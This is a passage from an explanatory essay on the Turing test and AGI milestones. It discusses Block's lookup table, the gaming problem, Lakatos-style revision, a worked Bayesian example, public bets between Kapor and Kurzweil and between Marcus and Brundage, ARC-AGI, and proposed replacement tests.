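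Not everyone agrees that the table would be unintelligent. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, imagines that scientists have written a program that models a human mind. Programmers often speed up a program by working out answers in advance and storing them. If they did this thoroughly enough, the program would become Block's table without needing a team of writers. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should credit the faster version too. But this assumes that a program keeps its intelligence when stored answers replace the steps that led to them, which Block denies. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disagrees with Block for a different reason, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

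Block's paper also describes a machine that matters more for real chatbots than the giant table. Block points out that ordinary people misread sentences, get bored and ramble. A program that only had to do as well as they do might combine a fairly small table with some of ELIZA's tricks, and physics doesn't rule this out. But McDermott complains that many people have concluded from the conceivable table that programmers always have enough tricks to fake intelligence. The table argument doesn't support that belief, because it only works if the table is complete. Experiments are needed to find out whether tricks are enough, and the result depends on what the interrogators ask.

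Shieber compares questioning a machine to throwing darts at random to find out how much of a board is red. If less than half of the board is red, the chance that at least 75 of 100 darts will hit red is below 1 in 500. In the same way, sensible answers to a random sample of questions are good evidence of a general capacity to answer sensibly. But the questions must come from the whole range that could be asked, and interrogators in the 2025 games mostly made small talk, which covers a small part of that range.

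### When the training text contains the signs

An LLM has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, though it doesn't store a reply for every conversation. A system trained on human text can reproduce the signs of a mind whether or not it has one. In 2023 the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch named this the gaming problem.

Researchers who study sentience, the capacity to feel, look for signs of pain in animals, such as a crab tending its wound. The crab can't have learned this from descriptions of pain. An LLM's training text, however, contains countless descriptions of pain and joy, and much discussion of what would convince people that a machine was conscious. The model can reproduce these descriptions without intending to deceive anyone. They are much weaker evidence of sentience than they would be from a creature that had never seen them, though they aren't evidence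 that the model feels nothing.

The gaming problem is less serious for some abilities than for others. A model can describe grief without grieving, but it can hardly keep producing valid new proofs without some skill at mathematics. Casual conversation falls somewhere in between.

How much a pass means also depends on what the system was designed to do. *The flawed Turing test*, a post on LessWrong, imagines an AI designed to track rats across a city. If it unexpectedly passed a Turing test, the post argues, people could conclude that it was very likely intelligent or conscious. A machine designed to pass the test is much less impressive, and the post predicted that the first machines to pass would be of this kind. GPT-4.5, a general-purpose model with a persona chosen for the test, falls between the two cases.

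### Revisions that only patch a failure

An honest reason for changing a standard can look much like an excuse. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, writing around 1970, offered a way to tell them apart. Scientists seldom abandon a theory the first time it fails, and he thought they were right not to. They protect its central claims, the "hard core", and change the assumptions around it. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if these changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if each change only explains away the latest failure.

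In the nineteenth century the planet Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted. Astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations had put it. When Mercury strayed as well, they supposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, was responsible. Nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained Mercury's orbit without it. Both suggestions protected Newton's laws, and both were reasonable because each gave astronomers a place to look.

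Suppose a sceptic's hard core, the claim they protect from revision, is that LLMs lack general intelligence. After GPT-4.5 passes the test, the sceptic says that it won through small talk and a well-chosen persona. This is a good revision because it makes predictions. The model should do worse without the persona, as it did, and worse against interrogators who ask harder questions, which researchers can test. If the sceptic says only that the test must have been too easy, the revision is weaker because it makes no predictions.

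Enthusiasts protect a hard core too. When a model fails, they may blame the prompt, the settings or an outdated version. Any of these may be the cause, but anyone who offers such an explanation should expect the model to succeed once the problem is fixed.

Lakatos thought that nobody could tell immediately whether a research programme was degenerating, because a struggling one may recover. One convenient excuse therefore proves little about the person who makes it, but a long series of excuses that led to no successful predictions is much better evidence.

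### What a pass is worth: an invented example

Probability makes it easier to see what someone is revising when they decide a test was too easy. The numbers in this example are invented.

A researcher plans to give a Turing test to 1,000 chatbots. She thinks 10% of them are generally competent, meaning they can do many different kinds of task well. She expects 80% of the competent chatbots to pass and only 2% of the others. She then learns that many chatbots can pass with just small talk and a persona, so she raises her estimate for the others from 2% to 40%.

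| | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Competent chatbots that pass | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Other chatbots that pass | 18 of 900 | 360 of 900 |
| Share of passing chatbots that are competent | 82% (80 of 98) | 18% (80 of 440) |
| Likelihood ratio | 40 | 2 |

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a result is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. At first the researcher thought a competent chatbot was 40 times as likely to pass as an incompetent one. Now she thinks it is only twice as likely, so a pass raises her belief that a chatbot is competent from 10% to 18% rather than to 82%. She has changed her opinion of the test, but not what she means by competence or how common she thinks it is.

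She could have chosen the new figure to get the answer she wanted. If she had raised it to 80%, a pass would have left her belief at exactly 10%, and someone determined to remain unimpressed can do that with any test. So the revision is fair only if she has evidence for the new figure apart from her dislike of the result. The GPT-4.5 test provides such evidence, because the interrogators made small talk and relied on slang and typos. ELIZA's low win rate is evidence against the revision, because it suggests that very simple programs still fail. The pass rate for systems that are fluent but not generally competent matters most, but it is hard to measure while people disagree about which systems those are.

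She must also apply the new figure to every system and every result. Before the revision, a failed test would have lowered her belief in a chatbot's competence from 10% to about 2.2%. Now a failure would lower it only to about 3.6%. A critic who says that passing means little should therefore also put less weight on the years when chatbots failed.

The persona experiment suggests that the first figure, 80%, was also too high. GPT-4.5 was just as competent without its persona, yet it usually lost. If competent systems often fail because they have the wrong instructions, that figure might have to be lowered. At 40% it would equal the other figure, and the test would provide no evidence about competence.

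Weak evidence can still add up. If a chatbot passed four separate tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, the researcher's belief would rise from 10% to 64%. A critic who correctly finds a weakness in each test can't dismiss all four together as worthless. But this calculation assumes the tests are independent. If the same shortcut would get a machine through all of them, passing four is little more evidence than passing one.

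### Fair comparisons with people

A new standard can also be unfair because it is stricter for machines than for people. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, distinguish performance (how well a system does on a task) from competence (its capacity to do the task under ideal conditions). A student who cheats can perform well without competence, while one who knows the subject but panics can perform badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf say that researchers who study LLMs usually look for good performance without competence and overlook the possibility that a model is competent but performs badly.

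Millière and Rathkopf call one form of this bias auxiliary oversight, the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of competence. In one experiment, people did better than language models on sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher gave the models a few examples, they did as well as people or better.

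They call the other form mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a system lacks real competence because it works differently from a person. In their example, a model that had memorised a huge table of sums couldn't add, because it would fail on any sum that wasn't in the table. A model that had learned a general method could add, even if no human had ever used it. This agrees with Block, who denied intelligence to the lookup table but not to the Martians.

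It isn't always obvious which conditions are fair. Some researchers found that LLMs matched people on letter puzzles, in which ABC becomes ABE and the solver must change MNO in the same way. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. The first group answered that the scrambled version requires counting letters, which LLMs do badly without a tool such as a counting program. Researchers can test both explanations by giving the models such a tool and seeing whether their scores recover.

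GPT-4.5's losses without a persona raise the same difficulty, because the model may have been able to write like a student but did not do so.

### Four questions for both sides

These arguments lead to four questions about any new standard, or any new objection to an old one:

1. Did anyone state the objection before the result?
2. Does it name a mechanism that somebody can check?
3. Would people pass the new standard under the same conditions?
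4. What result would change the speaker's mind?

If an objection predates the result, nobody invented it to escape that result. The two main complaints about GPT-4.5's pass both do. Block wrote about gullible judges in 1981, and *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) lists as common the complaint that the test measures humanness rather than intelligence. A late objection may still be correct, since nobody could have found Jones's method suspicious before learning what it was, but it depends more heavily on the other three answers.

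The second question distinguishes the objection "it won through small talk" from the objection "it must have been a trick". The third matters because a standard that most people would fail can't be a standard for human-level intelligence. A superhuman standard can still be reasonable for other purposes, as when engineers want a machine that flies aeroplanes to be more reliable than a pilot. The fourth question, which comes from Lakatos, matters because a view that no result could count against no longer makes predictions.

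Enthusiasts should answer the same questions about their milestones. Did they name the milestone before a machine reached it? Have they checked whether the machine could have reached it by a shortcut? Would they draw the same conclusion if ELIZA had reached it? What failure would make them withdraw their claim?

The questions test how someone argues, and a person who argues badly may still be right.

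### A critic and an enthusiast

Vannacci wrote to *Nature* that token prediction is enough to explain what LLMs do. The charge of moving the goalposts only partly fits him. He wrote after the machines had succeeded, but he named a mechanism, and his underlying idea that inner processes matter is at least as old as Block's paper.

But "token prediction" names only a task, so it is much less specific than Block's mechanism, a search through stored replies, which is plainly too simple to count as thought. Millière and Rathkopf describe a small network that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. It first memorised answers and also developed a general method, and later in training it discarded the memorised answers. It was predicting outputs throughout, so nobody could have learned from a description of its task whether it was remembering or calculating.

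Vannacci does worst on the last two questions, because people could fail his standard if neuroscience advances, and a computer could never meet the standard if its builders understood how it worked. He could improve his case by naming something that token prediction can't produce, then waiting to see whether a model produces it.

Chen and colleagues, who argued in *Nature* that LLMs already have human-level intelligence, are strongest on the comparison with people, because they based their standard on what an ordinary person can do. They published their three tiers after machines had reached the first two, although others had named some of the milestones earlier. They don't say much about how LLMs work, but others can check their claim that the models solve new problems if they search earlier publications for each solution.

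They are weakest on the fourth question. Because they don't require a general intelligence to be perfect, a defender can excuse any single failure as a mistake that people make too. To make the claim testable, they would have to say what pattern of failures would count against it. One possible pattern is that a model solves a problem but regularly fails when someone rewords it in a way that wouldn't trouble a person.

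### Why the questions can't settle consciousness

The four questions work best for competence, because people can agree on what a competent system would do. They don't establish whether a machine is conscious. Researchers don't agree on which mechanisms produce consciousness, so we learn little from naming one. Comparing machines with people doesn't help either, because everyone assumes other people are conscious without requiring them to pass a test.

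It is also hard to say what result should change anyone's mind. Because of the gaming problem, a chatbot's claim to have feelings is very weak evidence that it has them, and a denial is weak evidence too, since developers can train a model to say it feels nothing. Examining the system's internal workings might provide better evidence, but people would still have to agree on what to look for.

Near the end of his paper, Block describes a robot that looks and acts exactly like a particular person. Its computer contains a complete description of that person's psychology, works out what they would say or do, and makes the robot do it. Block thought it far from obvious that a machine has experiences just because it processes descriptions of someone else's. According to Shieber, Block later said his remarks about the robot went too far. Everyone who learns how Jones won at chess agrees that he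 is no genius, but two people could know every step of the robot's processing and still disagree about whether it feels anything.

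## What did the two sides commit to in advance, and how has it turned out?

A few people on both sides wrote down in advance what a machine would have to do, and by when. The two best-known bets are still open. Mitch Kapor and Ray Kurzweil's runs until the end of 2029, and Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage's until the end of 2027. So far the terms have been more useful for preventing premature claims of victory than for exposing moved goalposts, because GPT-4.5's five-minute games fall far short of what most of the terms require.

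### Kapor against Kurzweil

In 2002 Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor thought a computer couldn't understand human experience and emotion well enough to impersonate a person. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

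Turing left most details of his test open, so the two men had to supply them. KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the procedure:

1. Kapor and Kurzweil, or people they name, choose a third person to join them on a committee. If they can't agree, the foundation chooses someone with a middle position.
2. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils". The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation.
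3. Each judge chats by text for two hours with each of four candidates, the computer and the three foils. This makes 24 hours of interviews.
4. Each judge says whether each candidate is human or machine, and ranks the four from least to most human.
5. The computer passes if at least two judges take it for human and its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the foils.

In Jones and Bergen's main experiments, interrogators had at most five minutes for a machine and a person together, while a judge in this bet would have two hours for the computer alone. But the rules would allow GPT-4.5's persona, because the computer and the foils may invent their life histories. The rules also forbid the judges and foils to use AI. This ban could matter in 2029, since Zhang and colleagues found that software recognised machine text better than people did.

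With only three judges, luck could decide a trial. If the judges can't tell the computer from the foils and each picks one of the four candidates at random as the machine, at least two will take the computer for human about 84% of the time, though it would still have to do well enough in the ranking. Each session has at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. Kurzweil can also call for extra sessions before 2029 if he raises the money, although the foundation doesn't have to run more than two extra sessions.

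The rules let Kapor and Kurzweil amend them together, but only if a rule is inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out, or contrary to Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence. Neither can demand a harder or easier test just because he dislikes a result.

Kurzweil could have claimed victory in 2014, when the University of Reading announced that Eugene Goostman had passed, but he rejected the university's claim. The bet's page still showed no winner in April 2026, and nobody has published the result of a session under these rules. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, whether an AI would pass under the bet's rules before 2030. In October 2025 their combined forecast was an 85% chance.

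### A forecast that depends on a defunct contest

Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general AI". *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) lists four conditions that a single system must meet. Three concern school mathematics, ambiguous pronouns and the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. The fourth is that the system can reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver medal.

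*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 forum post, describes the format of the 2018 final. Four judges each played four rounds. In each round a judge had 25 minutes to question one program and one person, and a program had to fool half the judges to win silver. The post calls this the hardest of the four conditions, because judges can keep probing any weakness they find.

| | Jones and Bergen, five-minute games | Loebner silver medal | Kapor and Kurzweil |
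|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to 5 minutes for a machine and a person | 25 minutes for a machine and a person | 2 hours with each candidate |
| Judges | Students and paid online workers | Four judges | Three judges chosen by a committee |
| Pass mark | Win rate not significantly below 50% | Fool half the judges | Fool two of three judges and rank level with at least two of three people |

Even a perfect imitator, with a 50% chance of being mistaken for the human by each judge, would fool at least two of the four and win the silver medal only 69% of the time. At GPT-5's 59% win rate in the 15-minute games, the chance would be about 81%. But the interrogators in those games were ordinary paid workers, and experts with 25 minutes would probably spot the machine more often.

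Forecasters' dates for weakly general AI have moved both earlier and later. According to The Decoder, the median was 2050 in early 2020 and later moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. Metaculus showed a median of 19 April 2027 at the end of August 2025, and Anthony's question showed 17 October 2027 two months later. By 20 June 2026, the January 2026 date had passed and Metaculus showed 23 June 2028. By 26 July it showed 23 August 2028. The expected wait grew from less than 20 months at the end of August 2025 to about 25 months eleven months later.

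Other forecasts suggest that AI progress has exceeded expectations. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events), AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred. He had made the same mistake.

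The question's wording may explain some of the delay. The Loebner Prize no longer exists, so someone would have to organise an equivalent test, and AI companies have little commercial reason to build a product that can win it. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot won the bronze medal in 2018, pointed out that a program that knows the exact population of Norway doesn't seem very human. Answering "no idea" would seem more human but be less useful, so a company could have a system that meets any sensible definition of weakly general AI and never train it to answer that way.

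Other forecasters have written stricter tests. One question on Metaculus (2022) asks when an AI will pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, in which expert judges have at least two hours and do their best to expose it. In October 2025 the median forecast was 10 May 2029. *AGI When?*, a play-money prediction market, also requires at least two hours. When Jones and Bergen published GPT-4.5's 73% win rate, one participant pointed out that their five-minute conversations were too short to count, even though he had just bet on a pass in 2025 or 2026. He still thought the result was strong evidence that a full pass was close.

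### Marcus's television test

Marcus ended his 2014 New Yorker essay by proposing a comprehension challenge, in which a program watches a television show or video it hasn't seen before and answers questions about it. In 2025 he gave harder examples, such as following four seasons of the drama *Succession* and explaining who is lying to whom, and why. He said that systems such as Google's Gemini could do this sort of thing a little but often made things up.

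Nobody had fully run the challenge by then, and no full version has appeared since. Marcus estimated that it would cost $25 million to $50 million, because people would have to write the questions and perhaps mark the answers by hand. They would also need new questions all the time, because viewers post analyses of popular programmes within hours, and a model that had read those analyses would have an advantage over a person watching for the first time.

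He offered to bet that no current system would come close to human performance if somebody built the test properly. This commitment is weaker than it sounds because he didn't say what score would count as close. He was talking about the systems of April 2025, so a good score by a later model wouldn't prove him wrong. The bet also can't be settled until somebody pays for the test.

### Marcus against Brundage

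Marcus has made firmer offers. In 2022 he challenged Elon Musk, who expected AGI by 2029, to bet on five tasks. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) report that other experts added money until the pool reached $500,000, and that Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet alongside the one between Kapor and Kurzweil. Musk did not reply.

On 30 December 2024 Marcus found an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks at three levels:

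- Four are for ordinary adults. The AI must follow a new film and know when to laugh, answer questions about a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learn almost any new video game within hours.
- Two are for experts. It must write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases, and produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
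- Four are for the most accomplished people. It must write books that could win a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays that could win an Oscar, make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and convert published proofs into a form that software can check.

If AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. The odds are fair to Brundage only if he is at least about 91% sure of winning. Judges acceptable to both men will decide the outcome, and they can consult anyone and take months. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but only with up to about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

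The film task is close to the comprehension challenge, and Marcus had already proposed the coding and proof tasks to Musk in 2022. This is good evidence that he has kept the same standard. He told Communications of the ACM in an interview that LLMs "pretty arguably" pass the Turing test. Passing it wouldn't help Brundage, though, because none of the ten tasks involves imitating a person.

Marcus and Brundage have amended two tasks since they made the bet. They specified that the biographies and obituaries must match New York Times obituaries in length and quality. They also narrowed the proof task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, because published proofs often depend on results that nobody has yet put into a form software can use. They agreed to use only proofs that build on existing libraries of results in that form, or that need a limited amount of extra reading, and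 to require 20 successes out of 20. They made the proof task easier in public, for a reason anyone can check, before they knew whether a machine would succeed at it.

Even if a system completes every task on the first two levels, Brundage needs two from the third to win, so at least one has to be a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery. One commenter thought these tasks were closer to superintelligence than to AGI and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal. Most people would fail them too, so the bet is a poor test of ordinary human-level intelligence, though it is fair to Brundage, who accepted the list.

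In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. They weren't pessimistic about AI in general, since related forecasts gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about novels before 2030 and a 90% chance that it would convert arbitrary proofs. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. The judges have not ruled on the bet, which has more than a year to run.

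### ARC-AGI, a standard replaced in public

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1, in his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had.

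Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out that rule and apply it to another grid. The rules use simple ideas such as counting, symmetry and objects, but they differ between puzzles, so memorising old answers should help very little.

Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) shows a median forecast of July 2026 for that score, from only four forecasters. The question resolved on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced the results of its o3 model. Chollet wrote the same day that passing ARC did not amount to AGI, and that early results suggested o3 would struggle with a second version already in preparation. He also wrote that people would know AGI had arrived when it became impossible to create tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

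Chollet announced the second version of his test before anyone had passed the first, and he let the scores on the first stand. This counts against the charge that he moved the goalposts by introducing a harder test after each success. His standard was the gap between people and machines, and he used each set of puzzles to look for it. He also kept the comparison fair by requiring that ordinary people be able to do the tasks.

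His stopping rule has a weakness. Designers look for tasks that current models fail, so a low score on the first day partly reflects how they chose the tasks. They may also keep finding some odd task that machines fail long after machines have become better than people at nearly everything else. The rule would be firmer if it limited how long or how hard designers could search.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive games. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists the best AI score at release as 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July.

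On 3 September the foundation reported, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), that OpenAI's new flagship model had scored 62.7% with the standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games, and the standard one is the same for every company's models. With another harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day. As with GPT-4.5's persona, the score depended heavily on what people had built around the model. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models.

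OpenAI said Astra "saturates" the test, meaning its score leaves almost no room for improvement. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, which is consistent with what Chollet wrote in December 2024. To conclude from Astra's score that AGI had arrived, he would have to show that nobody can design another test that is easy for people and hard for Astra.

### Replacements for the Turing test

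ARC is one of many proposed successors to the Turing test. Scientific American described earlier ones, including Marcus's comprehension challenge, a construction challenge to test perception and physical action, and the standardised exams that schoolchildren take.

The philosopher Markus Pantsar's proposal is the closest to Turing's. In his community-based test, which Elaph describes, researchers place an AI in an existing group, such as an online community of mathematicians, without telling the members, and later check whether they have realised that it is a machine. Pantsar thinks people should judge intelligence in the settings where they use it, and that his test would encourage developers to make systems useful. It would also address the complaint about five minutes of small talk, because members would notice a mathematician who contributed nothing for weeks.

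But anyone running the test would have to deceive people who hadn't agreed to take part. Pantsar also wants laws requiring AI systems to disclose that they are AI, and those laws would prohibit his own test unless they exempted research.

George Mappouras, a software engineer in California, would recognise a machine as AGI if, given all the information it needs, it could create new scientific knowledge and explain it. His test doesn't involve deception, but it holds machines to a higher standard than ordinary people, most of whom have never made a scientific discovery. To support his doubts about current chatbots, he notes that they can explain how a clock works but usually fail to draw one showing a given time. Better image software could fix the drawings without settling whether the system understands clocks.

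Cameron Jones defends the original Turing test. He told Elaph that it can probe flexible intelligence because interrogators can ask anything, and that replacing it with another fixed benchmark would mean misunderstanding Turing. He also thinks it is worth tracking how well machines can pass for people, since so much social life is online. This second reason is stronger, because interrogators in his experiments seldom asked hard questions.

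Some researchers want to stop looking for a single successor to the Turing test. *The next Turing tests* (Hernandez-Orallo, Collins and colleagues, Science, August 2026) argues that evaluation should centre on "diversity, partnership, and systemicity". *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a research centre at Cambridge, explains that the Science article moves away from asking whether AI can imitate, match or replace a person. *From Imitation to Insight*, from King's E-Lab, similarly favours tests of how systems learn, reason and affect people. These may be better ways to evaluate AI, but they don't specify a result that would make a sceptic or an enthusiast admit to being wrong.

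### A panel for one contract

The October 2025 agreement requires independent experts to verify any claim by OpenAI that it has reached AGI, and it also attaches financial consequences to such a claim. According to Scientific American, Microsoft, which first invested $1 billion in 2019, keeps special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI says it has reached AGI, and has rights to later models through 2032. OpenAI may therefore have a reason to make the claim early.

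The panel could stop a premature claim of AGI, but it acts only if OpenAI makes a claim, so it can't declare that OpenAI reached AGI and kept quiet. Passing a Turing test is also neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting OpenAI's economic definition of AGI.

### Who would have to accept the result?

| Commitment | Who agreed to the terms | What a result would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Kapor and Kurzweil | Both men | Whether a computer passed a long Turing test by the end of 2029 |
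| Weakly general AI question | Forecasters who chose to take part | When one system met four conditions |
| Comprehension challenge | Marcus alone | How well the systems of April 2025 understood video |
| Marcus and Brundage | Both men | Whether AI could do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Its designers | How well a model learns unfamiliar games |
| OpenAI and Microsoft's panel | The two companies | Whether a claim of AGI counts under their contract |
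| Pantsar's community test | Nobody yet | Whether a group noticed that a member was a machine |

Only the two bets bind named people on opposite sides. Kapor can't complain afterwards that the judges were amateurs, because he or his representative will have helped choose them, and Kurzweil can't shorten the interviews. But Marcus never accepted any form of the Turing test, so he wouldn't have to change his mind about machine intelligence if Kapor lost.

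Marcus and Brundage went further and agreed in advance that completing eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general. They made no such agreement about failure. If AI completes only seven, Brundage will owe $20,000, but he could still reasonably believe that the systems are generally intelligent.
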